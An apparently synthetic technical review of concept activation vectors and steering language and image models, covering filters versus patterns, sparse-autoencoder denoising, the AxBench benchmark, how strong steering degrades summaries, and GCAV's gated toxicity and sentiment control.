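*Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) gives an example of the problem. Suppose a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age, and blood pressure normally rises with age. A good predictor of the disease subtracts the rise explained by age, so it gives age a negative weight. Yet making a patient younger would not affect the disease. Statisticians call a variable like age a suppressor, because it improves the prediction only by removing irrelevant variation from another variable.

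The same thing can happen with two numbers in an activation. Suppose the average concept example is at (1, 0) and the average comparison example is at (−1, 0), so the class means differ by (2, 0). Within each class, both numbers are normally distributed with variance 1, and their covariance is 0.8, so they tend to rise and fall together. The second number has the same distribution in both classes, so it can't be used on its own to tell them apart.

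The optimal linear classifier multiplies the mean difference by the inverse of the covariance matrix:

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋), where Σ has rows (1, 0.8) and (0.8, 1)

The inverse of Σ is proportional to the matrix with rows (1, −0.8) and (−0.8, 1), so w is proportional to (1, −0.8), about 39 degrees away from the mean difference. The negative weight works like the weight on age. When the second number is high, the first is probably high for reasons unrelated to the concept, and the classifier subtracts the expected excess.

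Each method finds a different direction in this example. The separation below is the distance between the class means along the direction, divided by the standard deviation within a class. The accuracy is for a boundary halfway between the means.

| Method | Direction | Angle from the mean difference | Separation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal classifier | (1, −0.8) | −39° | 3.3 | 95% |
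| Least-squares classifier with penalty 1 | (1, −0.4) | −22° | 2.8 | 92% |
| Difference of means | (1, 0) | 0° | 2.0 | 84% |
| First principal component | (0.87, 0.48) | +29° | 1.4 | 75% |

The optimal classifier's direction is the best one for detecting the concept, but steering along it also changes the second number. Raising the first number by 2, the full distance between the classes, lowers the second by 1.6, so an average comparison activation moves from (−1, 0) to (1, −1.6). Only about 3 per cent of concept activations are at least that far from their average, using a distance that accounts for the covariance. Yet the classifier assigns the concept a higher probability there than at (1, 0), because a high first number is stronger evidence of the concept when the second is low. A researcher who judged the steering by that probability would miss the problem. Steering along the difference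 of means moves the same activation to (1, 0), the average of the concept examples.

### Filters and patterns

The distinction comes from brain imaging. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) call the classifier's weights a filter, because they extract a signal from the data. The "pattern" is the vector that shows how strongly each measurement reflects that signal. In their simplest example, one sensor records the signal plus a heartbeat, and a second records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second reading from the first recovers the signal perfectly, so the filter is (1, −1). The pattern is (1, 0), because the signal reaches only the first sensor. In another example, the filter gives twice as much weight to the uninformative sensor as to the informative one. Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon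 who used filter weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

Multiplying a filter by the data's covariance matrix, Σ, converts it into a pattern, as *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) explains. In the worked example, Σ times (1, −0.8) is (0.36, 0), which points along the mean difference and gives the suppressor no weight.

Pahde and colleagues applied the idea to CAVs. A filter predicts the label from the activation, whereas their pattern-based CAV predicts the activation from the label. They fit a straight line to each number in the activation, and the slopes form the vector:

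v = covariance of h and t / variance of t

With only two label values, this vector points in the same direction as the difference of means. It also adjusts correctly to the scale of each number in an activation. If one number becomes a thousand times larger for every input, its entry in the vector also becomes a thousand times larger, which is the change needed to cross the same gap between the two classes. In unpenalised logistic regression, the corresponding weight becomes a thousand times smaller instead. Rescaling the activations before training reduces this problem, but Pahde and colleagues say that people who train CAVs commonly skip this step.

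The distinction between filter and pattern also matters for erasing a concept. In the worked example, removing the component of every activation along the filter (1, −0.8) leaves the direction (0.8, 1), in which the class means still differ, so a new classifier would reach about 68 per cent accuracy. Removing the component along the pattern (1, 0) leaves only the second number, which has the same distribution in both classes. In tests of real networks on bird photographs, however, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that projecting out a concept's direction could leave information in the covariance of the activations, where a quadratic classifier could still read it (*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*).

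The pattern is the right direction only if everything else in the activation is unrelated to the label. If the striped photographs also show more clothing than the comparison photographs, the mean difference includes clothing, and converting between filter and pattern cannot remove it. Changing the estimator therefore doesn't remove the need for better comparison examples.

### What Pahde and colleagues measured

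To compare filters and patterns in real networks, Pahde and colleagues needed to know the true direction of a concept, so they created concepts they could add to or remove from an image. They added a timestamp to 1 per cent of the melanoma images in ISIC2019, a collection of skin lesion photographs, and brightened 20 per cent of the images in one age group in a set of hand X-rays. They also generated cartoon birds in ten classes, each defined by a single part, such as a red wing of a certain shape. The difference between an image's activations with and without the concept gave the true direction for that image.

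In all 13 convolutional layers of the image classifier VGG16, and on all three datasets, the pattern had a higher cosine similarity to the true direction than the SVM's filter did. The filter was better at separating images with the concept from images without it. The similarity result follows partly from how the test defines the true direction, as the average difference between matched images. The pattern is a difference of means, which estimates much the same quantity. The result confirms that filters diverge from that quantity in real networks, but it is weaker evidence that patterns will be more useful.

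Tests of usefulness are therefore more informative. Pahde and colleagues could check TCAV on the cartoon birds because a network can recognise each class only from its defining part. In VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, the pattern gave the strongest possible TCAV result, while the filters understated the networks' dependence on the part. In ResNet18, every method gave the strongest possible result.

They then tried to stop networks from using the timestamp and the brightness as shortcuts. They trained each network a little further with a penalty on the squared sensitivity of its output along the CAV, then tested it on images that all carried the misleading feature. In VGG16, accuracy on the skin images was 28 per cent before correction, 36 per cent after correction with the SVM's filter, and 69 per cent after correction with the pattern. For the X-rays, the figures were 50, 70 and 75 per cent.

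Correcting with the pattern did not always work best. In ResNet18, it gave 67 per cent accuracy on the altered X-rays, compared with 73 for the SVM and 74 for logistic regression. In the same network, the pattern did better on the altered skin images, at 73 per cent against 59 for the SVM, but accuracy on unaltered images fell from 84 to 76 per cent. For band-aids, a real feature of some skin photographs, the methods gave similar accuracy. Pahde and colleagues suggest that the networks hardly relied on the band-aids in some cases, which would leave little to correct.

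They recommend filters for tasks that depend on detecting a concept and patterns for tasks that depend on its direction. For gated steering, this suggests using a classifier for the gate and a difference of means for the steering direction, even when both are computed from the same examples.

### How much the vector depends on the sample

Sampling error can turn the vector away from the concept even when the estimator is well chosen. Wenkmann and Garreau report that the vector's variance is inversely related to the number of random examples. For a difference of means, the random examples contribute exactly the total variance of their activations divided by their number. In tests with 10 to 300 random examples, the classifier type, layer, activation scaling and regularisation changed the size of the variance but had little effect on how fast it fell as the number of examples grew.

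However, adding random examples does not reduce the error that comes from having few concept examples. For example, a layer might have 4,096 independent activations, each with variance 1 within a class, and a true difference of length 10 between the class means. With 30 examples in each set, the estimated difference would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.52 to the true one. Unlimited random examples would raise this only to about 0.65, while unlimited random examples and 300 concept examples would raise it to about 0.94. Activations in real networks are not independent, so the figures would differ, but once random examples are plentiful, adding concept examples improves the vector more than adding further random ones.

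More data also doesn't turn a filter into a pattern. In the worked example, an unpenalised logistic regression converges on (1, −0.8), not (1, 0), as the number of examples grows. Wenkmann and Garreau report that different ways of computing CAVs gave very similar vectors in their experiments, which seems to conflict with Pahde and colleagues' results. Differences in regularisation and scaling could explain part of this, since a strong penalty pulls a classifier towards the difference of means. Wenkmann and Garreau also had a different aim. They set out to measure stability and had no true direction to compare with, so agreement between their methods does not show that the vectors were accurate.

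### Removing noise with sparse autoencoders

Zhao and colleagues try to clean the activations before computing a vector. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to represent an activation with many features, only a few of which are active at a time, and to reconstruct the activation from them. The autoencoder for Llama 3.1 8B has 131,072 features. They score each feature by the difference between its average value on the concept examples and its average on the others, divided by a measure of how much it varies within the sets. They multiply the values of the highest-scoring features by a factor between 10 and 100, leave the rest unchanged, and reconstruct the activations. They then compute the vector from these activations as usual, by logistic regression or difference of means.

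The reconstruction is a weighted sum of the features, so the new difference of means is the old one plus an amplified contribution from the selected features. Zhao and colleagues call this denoising, although the noise is still there and only makes up a smaller share of the vector.

They tested the vectors on 50 open-ended prompts per concept, with GPT-4.1 mini judging the replies. The success rate is the increase in the number of replies showing the desired behaviour, compared with no steering, as a percentage of the 50. In Llama 3.1 8B, the rates before and after denoising were:

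| Concept | Logistic regression | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 10 → 22 | 18 → 24 |
| Accepting modification by humans | 6 → 20 | 28 → 30 |
| Preferring immediate rewards | 14 → 18 | 12 → 18 |
| Positive Amazon reviews | 18 → 22 | 38 → 44 |
| Left-leaning political speech | 12 → 22 | 20 → 36 |
| Positive tweets | −2 → 8 | −2 → 2 |

All twelve rates rose, by between 2 and 16 percentage points. The smallest gain partly reflects a low ceiling. Llama already accepted modification in 34 of the 50 replies without steering, so the highest possible rate was 32 per cent, and the denoised vector reached 30. Results in Gemma 2 2B were mixed. The rate for preferring immediate rewards rose from 10 to 24 per cent with logistic regression, but four of the twelve rates did not change and one fell from 10 to 8 per cent.

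With 50 prompts, each reply counts for 2 percentage points, so many of these gains amount to two or three replies. The denoised method has two extra settings, the number of features to amplify and the factor to amplify them by. For Llama, Zhao and colleagues tried 35 combinations of these (seven values of one, five of the other) and list no separate set of prompts for choosing among them. If they chose the best combination on the test prompts, some of the gain would come from that choice alone.

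Another experiment by Zhao and colleagues supports their explanation more directly. When they amplified features outside the selected group, the success rate generally fell as the amplification factor rose, although in some cases it stayed about the same. They suggest that the selection sometimes misses features that carry part of the concept, because an autoencoder can spread one concept over many features.

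## Does adding the vector to a model's activations change its behaviour?

Adding the vector often changes the model's behaviour, but how well a vector detects a concept is a poor predictor of how well it steers. For steering to work, later layers must respond to the altered activation much as they would to an input that showed the concept, and the usual CAV training does not ensure this. Researchers therefore choose the layer, tokens and strength largely by experiment, raising the strength until the behaviour changes or the output breaks down.

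### Removing a spurious feature from an image classifier

Clever Hans was a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading the examiner's body language. In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019) use the name for image features that help a classifier give the right answer for the wrong reason. They find such features in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, including watermarks on pictures of cartons and mannequin heads in pictures of stoles, a kind of shawl. They train a CAV to separate pictures with the unwanted feature from pictures of the same class without it, then use the vector to correct the network.

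One version of their method, which they call Class Artifact Compensation, needs no further training of the network. It replaces the activation h at the chosen layer with

h′ = h − (v · h)v + (v · z)v

where v is the CAV, with length one, and z is the average activation of the pictures without the feature. The second term removes the component of h along v, and the third puts back the component of an average clean picture. Every picture ends up at the same position along v, so the later layers can no longer use that position to tell pictures apart.

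Suppose the unwanted feature is stripes, with v = (0.6, 0.8) as before and a clean average of (1, 1). The clean position along v is 1.4. A striped picture at (2, 2) has a position of 2.8 and moves to (1.16, 0.88). A clean picture at (1.5, 1) has a position of 1.7 and moves a shorter distance, to (1.32, 0.76). Steering with a fixed strength would move both pictures by the same distance. Anders and colleagues assume that clean pictures hardly vary along v, so the correction leaves them almost unchanged. They also assume that all other concepts are perpendicular to v. They get v from a support vector machine, which finds a filter, so some of the unwanted feature may remain after the correction.

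In their simplest test, they coloured a fifth of the training images of one handwritten digit and trained a network, repeating this for each of the ten digits. All the networks were about 99 per cent accurate on test images coloured in the same proportion. When every test image was coloured, some networks' accuracy fell to about 10 per cent because they predicted the coloured digit every time. The projection raised average accuracy when half or all of the test images were coloured, though results varied widely between digits. Projecting along a random vector instead made accuracy much worse, so the direction mattered. Further training on images of all ten digits, some of them coloured, brought every network back close to its normal accuracy, but that method used coloured images instead of a CAV.

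Anders and colleagues added the mannequin-head vector to VGG16's activations for ImageNet pictures from 100 classes. At one layer, this changed the output in the expected direction, with the average score for the correct class falling from 0.91 to 0.48 and the score for the class "stole" rising from 0.11 to 0.53. Each picture's scores were divided by its highest score. After the projection, the two averages were 0.87 and 0.11. This recovery is weak evidence that the method removes the effect of real mannequin heads, because the projection resets the activations' position along the same vector that was added, so it is bound to undo most of the change.

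Maps of how much each part of a picture contributed to the class score give a better test, because they show the effect on features that were already in the photographs. At a later layer, the projection reduced the contribution of the mannequin heads in the stole pictures but failed for the pictures' rounded corners. All the examples with rounded corners showed the same person wearing the same blue stole, and the projection mainly reduced the contribution of the stole, while that of the corners rose. At an earlier layer, it correctly removed the corners' contribution. The projection generally worked best at early layers for simple features with a fixed position, and at later layers for more varied ones, such as mannequin heads.

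### The same vectors as detectors and as steering vectors

In a language model, the researcher adds the vector while the model writes, usually at every token. Li and colleagues used this approach in 2023 to steer models towards truthful answers and called it inference-time intervention. Such methods are hard to compare when researchers each choose a few concepts to test. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) therefore provides a benchmark that measures detection and steering for the same concepts, 500 for each of two layers in two versions of Gemma 2, an open Google model.

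The concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, come from a public list of descriptions of sparse autoencoder features. For each concept, Wu and colleagues collected 144 training examples. In half, another language model worked the concept into its answer to an instruction, and the other half were ordinary answers from Gemma. They measured detection by the chance that a text with the concept scores higher than a text without it, so guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. The texts without the concept included difficult cases that used a related word in a different sense.

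The steering test used ten general instructions per concept and 14 steering strengths. Five of the instructions were used to choose the best strength, and the other five to measure the result. A language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points each for including the concept, addressing the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is 3 divided by the sum of their reciprocals. Marks of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5. A zero for any of the three makes the overall score zero, so an answer that mentions the concept in every sentence but ignores the instruction scores zero.

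These are the averages over both models and both layers:

| Method | Detection | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning, edits to activations (LoReFT) | – | 0.741 |
| Fine-tuning, all weights | – | 0.676 |
| Fine-tuning, small added weights (LoRA) | – | 0.615 |
| One vector trained for both tasks (ReFT-r1) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
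| Autoencoder feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen by detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| First principal component | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The linear probe and the difference of means detect concepts equally well, but the difference of means has more than twice the probe's steering score. The probe even steers slightly worse than the first principal component, which is a poor detector. This fits the distinction between filters and patterns, though Wu and colleagues had no known true direction to compare the vectors with. The steering scores may also differ because Wu and colleagues multiplied each of the 14 strengths by the highest detection score the vector had produced, so the amount added to the activations may have varied between vectors.

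The autoencoder results support the same conclusion. Choosing the feature that best detected the training examples, instead of the one whose description matched the concept, raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917 but made steering slightly worse. In this test, detection accuracy was therefore not a helpful criterion for choosing a steering vector.

A vector trained directly for steering can also steer poorly. Wu and colleagues trained one type of vector only to make the desired answers more likely, and it had the lowest steering score of all, 0.026. Their ReFT-r1 vector, which has to both detect the concept and steer towards it, did much better. During training, they added this vector to the activations in proportion to its strongest detection scores for the text, and adjusted it to make answers containing the concept more likely.

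### Comparison with prompting and fine-tuning

Prompting had the highest steering score in AxBench. Wu and colleagues had another language model write a prompt for each concept, then put that prompt before the instruction. Prompting's advantage grew with model size. In the smaller Gemma model, prompting scored about 0.7 at both layers, while ReFT-r1 scored 0.63 and 0.51. In the larger one, prompting scored 1.07 at both layers, while ReFT-r1 scored 0.63 and 0.40. Fine-tuning also beat the vectors on average, but Wu and colleagues tested the version that changes all weights only on the smaller model and for 20 concepts.

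Gemma's developers trained it to follow instructions, which gives prompting an advantage, but that hardly matters to anyone who only wants a concept to appear in the text. The results may not extend to every use of steering, because the benchmark doesn't include, for example, inputs that try to override the prompt. But they show that a fixed vector needs some other justification if a sentence in the prompt can achieve the same change.

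Researchers have since questioned the autoencoder's low score. Wu and colleagues themselves suggested that poor feature descriptions were partly responsible. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replaced the descriptions, written by a language model, with topic tags from posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They measured how often each feature was active in each post and looked for features whose activity matched a tag, such as "baseball". They removed features that seemed unlikely to affect the output, then kept the 50 best matches per site.

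The steering method set the chosen feature to a fixed value and left the rest of the activation unchanged. This is the same as adding the feature's vector, scaled by the target value minus the current one. At several sites, the features steered the larger Gemma model about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but as a group they were still less effective than prompting.

This makes it hard to argue that autoencoder features are inherently bad for steering, but it does not establish a new ranking of steering methods. Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA score from Wu and colleagues, who measured it on different concepts. Common topics such as baseball may be easier to work into an answer than the often narrow concepts in AxBench, and prompting also scored higher on the new labels. Selecting the 50 best matches also favours the features, whereas Wu and colleagues sampled their concepts. Some of the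 improvement still comes from better features, because the selected ones steered better than random ones even when both kept their original descriptions. A fair comparison with the difference of means would need vectors for the same Stack Exchange topics, which Jørgensen and Hansen did not compute.

### Predicting where a vector will work

Trying every layer and many strengths is slow. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) proposes a measure called linear accessibility to predict whether steering will work. The model's final step normally turns the last layer's activation into token scores. Billa applies this step to an earlier layer's activation and checks whether the correct next token, such as "France" after "Paris is the capital of", gets the highest score. Linear accessibility is the share of prompts for which it does, and computing it requires no training.

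To compare concepts fairly, Billa wrote families of prompts with two possible answers, using about 22 prompts per answer and the same template throughout. The steering vector was the difference between the mean activations for the two answers, and Billa measured its effect as the increase in the probability of the target answer. Across 24 families, the rank correlation between a concept's highest accessibility at any layer and its largest steering effect was between 0.86 and 0.91 in five models, where 1 means the two orderings are identical. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering raised the probability of the target continent by 0.77. For concepts with accessibility below 0.05, steering typically changed the probability by less than 0.01.

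Part of this correlation comes from concepts at the bottom of the scale, where both numbers are close to zero. Among concepts with accessibility above 0.1, the correlation fell to about 0.5 in two of the smaller models but stayed at 0.84 or higher in three others. In those two models, accessibility therefore seems better for identifying concepts where steering will fail than for ranking the rest. It also didn't predict every failure. Gender had an accessibility of 0.50, but steering towards "she" raised the word's probability by only 0.012. Billa suggests there was little room for an increase because the model already gave "she" a probability of about 0.4.

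The measure also helped identify which layer to steer in Gemma 2 2B. For four of five broader groups of prompts, steering at the most accessible layer achieved at least 99.7 per cent of the best effect found across all 26 layers. For the fifth group, geography, it achieved almost none of that effect, because that layer was three layers too late. In another example, a vector at layer 22 made the model continue "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". The corresponding vector at layer 13, in the middle of the network, had no effect.

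Billa's most direct evidence on detection and steering comes from the same model. A logistic regression probe was more than 93 per cent accurate at every layer, yet adding the difference of means at early layers did not change the probability of the target answer. The early layers contained the information, but the later layers did not turn the added vector into the target token. Billa proposes that steering works when the vector, passed through the model's final step, gives a high score to the target token. This is most likely near the end of the network, where few layers remain to alter the vector.

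This explanation suits single-token answers but may not extend to longer text. In AxBench, the difference of means scored 0.297 when steering Gemma 2 2B at layer 10 and 0.178 at layer 20. The larger model also did better at the earlier of its two layers. Billa's groups of prompts had zero accessibility in Gemma 2 2B up to layer 15, so the measure would probably have favoured layer 20. The results may differ because raising the score of a few tokens is enough to change a one-word answer, whereas an essay about a concept needs many different words and has to stay relevant to the instruction. Billa sketches ways to extend the measure to longer answers but leaves a systematic test to future work.

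### How stronger steering damages text

*Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, 2025) shows the effect on longer text most clearly, using summaries of chats, news articles and scientific papers. Braun et al. steered the topic, sentiment, readability and toxicity of the summaries in 13 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. They computed each vector as a difference of means from 100 pairs of texts and added it in the middle or later layers, at strengths from −5 to 5.

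The vectors were not rescaled to length one, so a strength of 1 moves an activation by the full distance between the two averages, for example from the average negative text to the average positive one. A strength of 2 moves it twice as far, beyond the typical positive text. An ordinary summary probably starts somewhere between the averages, so it would pass the positive one at a strength below 1.

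Topic, sentiment and readability all responded at strengths up to 2. The sentiment of Llama 3.2 1B's news summaries, where zero is neutral, changed as follows:

| Method | Average sentiment |
|---|---|
| Strength −2 | −0.55 |
| Prompt asking for a negative tone | −0.30 |
| Neutral prompt, no steering | −0.08 |
| Strength 1 | 0.20 |
| Prompt asking for a positive tone | 0.27 |
| Strength 2 | 0.79 |

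Beyond a strength of about 2 in either direction, the summaries became substantially worse in every model. Braun and colleagues describe two stages. The model first invented facts that suited the vector. When steered towards positive sentiment, for example, it added happy events that were not in the article. This happened more with sentiment than with readability, which mostly concerns style. At higher strengths, the text broke down into repetitions of words associated with the vector. Measures of repetition and of overlap with a reference summary easily detect the second stage, but they may miss a single invented event in a fluent summary. The strength at which those measures begin to worsen may therefore be too high for uses where accuracy matters.

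Toxicity, by contrast, barely rose below a strength of 2, probably because of the models' safety training, and the quality of the text had already fallen sharply at that strength. The strengths at which a behaviour changes and the text breaks down therefore depend on the concept as well as the model. Larger models generally tolerated stronger steering.

AxBench shows the same conflict for other concepts. As Wu and colleagues increased the steering strength, answers followed the instruction less with every method. In the earlier layers, the concept itself also became less evident once the strength was too high.

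Braun and colleagues view steering more favourably than AxBench does, largely because they measure control and quality separately. Strong steering changed the summaries of small models more than prompting did, while the two were about equally effective in larger models. Prompting had almost no effect on quality. Combining prompting with moderate steering gave the best balance between control and quality. In Gemma 3 12B, an encouraging prompt and a steering strength of 0.5 moved average sentiment to about 0.5, which required a strength of about 1.5 without the prompt. But at a given strength, the combination reduced quality more than steering alone, so it is an advantage only if the steering strength is lowered.

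### Pushing inputs that need no change

A fixed strength also causes a problem when inputs differ. Suppose the vector is the average activations of positive texts minus those of negative texts, and it is added with a strength of 1. This moves an average negative text to the positive average, as intended. It also moves a text already at the positive average the same distance beyond it, which has no benefit and may reduce quality. Lowering the strength reduces this overshoot but leaves the negative text only partly corrected.

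The problem can build up as a language model writes, because each steered token influences the ones after it. After a few cheerful sentences, the context alone may be enough to keep the summary positive, but the vector still pushes every new token by the same amount.

Steering also affects inputs that have nothing to do with the concept. Billa measured this side effect on 50 unrelated prompts as the shift in next-token probabilities when the vector was added, then divided the intended effect by it. For arithmetic, the ratio was 0.84 at the most accessible layer and 0.094 at the middle layer. Steering at a better layer therefore produces more of the intended change for the same side effect, but the vector is still added at full strength on unrelated prompts. AxBench's steering scores don't measure this side effect, because the concept is supposed to appear for every test instruction. A method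 could score well on AxBench and still insert the concept into unrelated conversations.

Measuring the activation first can limit the effect of steering on ordinary pictures. Anders and colleagues shift each picture's activation along v only by the amount it differs from the clean average. For the two features they examined in detail, this correction changed the average class scores of ordinary pictures by no more than 0.03.

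Braun and colleagues tried a simple gate for summaries. Before each token, they measured how far the activation lay along the line from the average for negative examples to the average for positive ones, and didn't add the vector if the activation was already past the positive average. In Gemma 3 4B, the gate reduced the loss of quality but also weakened control over the text. They compared it with ungated steering at a strength of 1, so it's unclear whether the gate was better than using a lower strength for every token.

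## How can the concept classifier itself decide whether and how strongly to steer?

The gate that Braun and colleagues tried on summaries adds the whole vector whenever the text isn't already positive enough, however small the shortfall. A logistic classifier can also measure the shortfall. Its logit changes by a known amount for each unit of movement along the CAV, so the gap between the current logit and the desired one gives the strength. Zhang and colleagues use this in GCAV (Generation with Concept Activation Vector, AAAI 2025), where one classifier per layer supplies the direction, the gate and the strength.

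### GCAV-Input and GCAV-Output

To train the classifier for toxicity, Zhang and colleagues write pairs of prompts, one asking the model for toxic text and the other for harmless text. About 100 pairs are enough. For topics and styles, they have GPT-4o write the prompts, such as 100 questions about sports. They then record the model's activations at each layer and fit a logistic regression to them.

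GCAV-Input labels each activation by the kind of prompt that produced it. GCAV-Output starts from the same prompts but keeps only those whose replies match the label. For example, if a chat model refuses a prompt asking for an insult, GCAV-Input still counts the prompt as a toxic example, while GCAV-Output drops it.

### The smallest step that meets a limit

Suppose the aim is to remove a concept, and the user sets a limit p₀ on the classifier's probability. The corresponding limit on the logit is

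s₀ = ln(p₀ / (1 − p₀))

Moving the activation h by a strength a along v changes the logit from w · h + b to

w · (h + a × v) + b = w · h + b + a × ‖w‖

because v is w divided by its own length. Setting the new logit equal to s₀ and solving for a gives

strength = (s₀ − b − w · h) / ‖w‖

GCAV multiplies this by a gate, an indicator function that is 1 if the probability is above p₀ and 0 otherwise. To add a concept, GCAV uses the same formula, except that the indicator is 1 when the probability is below p₀.

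For example, a classifier with w = (3, 4) and b = −2 has ‖w‖ = 5, and a limit of 0.1 gives s₀ ≈ −2.20. The last column shows the effect of a fixed strength of −0.8, roughly midway between the two computed strengths.

| Activation | Logit | Probability | GCAV strength | New activation | Probability at fixed strength −0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 5 | 0.993 | −1.44 | (0.14, −0.15) | 0.731 |
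| (0.2, 0.1) | −1 | 0.269 | −0.24 | (0.06, −0.09) | 0.007 |
| (−0.5, 0.3) | −2.3 | 0.091 | 0 | unchanged | 0.002 |

GCAV brings the first two activations to a probability of 0.1 and leaves the third unchanged. The fixed strength leaves the first at 0.73, pushes the second far below 0.1, and moves the third unnecessarily.

Although the indicator is either on or off, the push grows smoothly from zero. An activation with a probability of 0.101 gets a strength of about −0.002. With a fixed strength behind the same gate, the push would jump from zero to full size at the limit, so a tiny classifier error could greatly change the output.

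The rule also resembles the correction that Anders and colleagues used on image classifiers, which moves every image's activation to the same position along v. GCAV does this only to activations on the wrong side of the limit and leaves the others unchanged.

### The strength depends on the classifier's confidence

Scaling w and b together changes the steering strength, even though every activation stays on the same side of the boundary. If a stronger penalty in training halved w and b in the example, the probability for (1, 1) would fall from 0.993 to 0.924, and the strength needed to lower it to 0.1 would change from −1.44 to −1.88. If w and b were instead ten times their original size, the strength would be −1.04. As they grow further, the strength approaches −1, which would move the activation exactly to the boundary, and the choice of p₀ makes less and less difference.

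This matters in practice when the classifier separates its training data perfectly. *RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that logistic regression then has no finite solution, since making w longer always reduces the loss. The regularization penalty therefore sets the length of w, and so helps set the steering strength. A probability limit of 0.1 can be taken literally only if about one in ten activations assigned that probability lead to toxic text.

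Gao and colleagues choose the penalty for each layer by accuracy on held-out data, then apply GCAV's rule with very strict limits: a probability of at least 0.9999 when steering towards a concept and at most 0.0001 when steering away. Depending on the concept and direction, between 54 and 83 per cent of the combinations of layer and prompt needed steering. The median strength was between 3.6 and 12.4, but the largest was 249, in the last layer they steered. Strengths are hard to compare across layers because activations differ in size. Still, the smallest step that meets a limit can be very large, and the rule does not prevent it from damaging the text.

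### Controlling several concepts together

When two vectors overlap, steering along one also changes the other classifier's logit, so steps that would each be right on their own can both fail when added together. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by choosing all the strengths at once. They minimise the sum of the absolute strengths while requiring the probability of each concept to be added to end up above its limit, and the probability of each concept to be removed to end up below its limit. A limit on a probability is also a limit on a logit, so each condition is linear in the strengths, and a standard optimiser, SLSQP, can find the solution.

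Suppose two classifiers have unit-length weight vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) and no constant terms. The activation is (1, 0), which gives logits of 1 and 0.6. The goal is a first logit of at most −1 and a second of at least 1. Calculating each steering strength separately gives −2 and 0.4. Applying both gives logits of −0.76 and −0.2, which miss their targets because the second push raises the first logit by 0.24 and the first push lowers the second logit by 1.2.

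If a and c are the two strengths, the joint conditions are

1 + a + 0.6c ≤ −1

0.6 + 0.6a + c ≥ 1

The solution with the smallest total strength is a = −3.5 and c = 2.5. It moves the activation to (−1, 2), where both logits are at their limits. The two pushes partly cancel, so the activation moves only 2.8 although the strengths add up to 6.

The strengths grow quickly as the vectors become more alike. The cosine similarity here is 0.6. At 0.9, with the same activation and limits, the strengths would be −11 and 10, and if the vectors were identical there would be no solution. The optimiser can allow for an overlap between two concepts, but it cannot distinguish overlap that comes from the model from overlap caused by poorly matched training examples.

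### Toxicity results

Zhang and colleagues tested GCAV on Llama 2 7B, a base model trained only to predict text, and on its chat version. They drew two sets of prompts, the 1,000 most toxic and 1,000 random ones, from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings that models often continue offensively. Perspective API, an automatic service, scored the continuations for toxicity from 0 to 1.

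The comparison included a prompt asking the model to avoid toxic text, and Arithmetic, which combines several sets of token probabilities as the model writes. It also included Turner and colleagues' ActAdd, which takes a vector from a pair of contrasting prompts and adds it at a fixed strength. The table gives the average toxicity, followed in brackets by the perplexity of the prompt and continuation combined. Lower is better for both.

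| Method | Chat, toxic prompts | Chat, random prompts | Base, toxic prompts | Base, random prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.181 (13.7) | 0.096 (19.2) | 0.415 (6.2) | 0.112 (3.1) |
| Prompt | 0.191 (60.0) | 0.101 (18.3) | 0.445 (4.3) | 0.125 (4.3) |
| Arithmetic | 0.163 (6.8) | 0.082 (7.3) | 0.214 (173.9) | 0.098 (244.2) |
| ActAdd | 0.162 (34.1) | 0.085 (12.6) | 0.403 (6.6) | 0.106 (3.1) |
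| GCAV-Input | 0.123 (8.2) | 0.067 (9.5) | 0.349 (4.4) | 0.101 (3.5) |
| GCAV-Output | 0.088 (21.3) | 0.062 (6.1) | 0.396 (5.5) | 0.100 (3.4) |

GCAV works best on the chat model. With toxic prompts, GCAV-Output cut toxicity by about half, but perplexity rose from 13.7 to 21.3. When Zhang and colleagues scored the continuation without its prompt, perplexity fell slightly, from 75 to 72, so the two measures give conflicting evidence about whether the text got worse. GCAV-Input reduced toxicity less and lowered perplexity on both measures.

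The gains on the base model are much smaller. On the toxic prompts, GCAV-Input reduced toxicity by 16 per cent and GCAV-Output by 4 per cent, barely more than ActAdd. On random prompts, GCAV-Input raised the perplexity of the continuation from 83 to 97, and GCAV-Output raised it to 101. Arithmetic had the lowest toxicity on both sets of prompts, but Zhang and colleagues leave it out of the base-model comparison because its answers were often harmless but useless fragments such as "What?" or "Me too".

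Each method has results at only one setting, with no trade-off curve, so we can't tell whether ActAdd at another strength would have matched GCAV's toxicity at the same perplexity.

### Sentiment results

To test sentiment steering, Zhang and colleagues gave the model the first 32 tokens of each of 1,000 negative film reviews and steered it to continue them positively. They used a separate sentiment classifier to check whether the continuations were positive.

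| Method | Chat, success | Chat, perplexity | Base, success | Base, perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.528 | 2.7 | 0.478 | 3.7 |
| Arithmetic | 0.484 | 10.4 | 0.496 | 45.4 |
| ActAdd | 0.424 | 24.9 | 0.455 | 3.7 |
| GCAV-Input | 0.501 | 16.7 | 0.469 | 4.4 |
| GCAV-Output | 0.557 | 5.1 | 0.483 | 4.0 |

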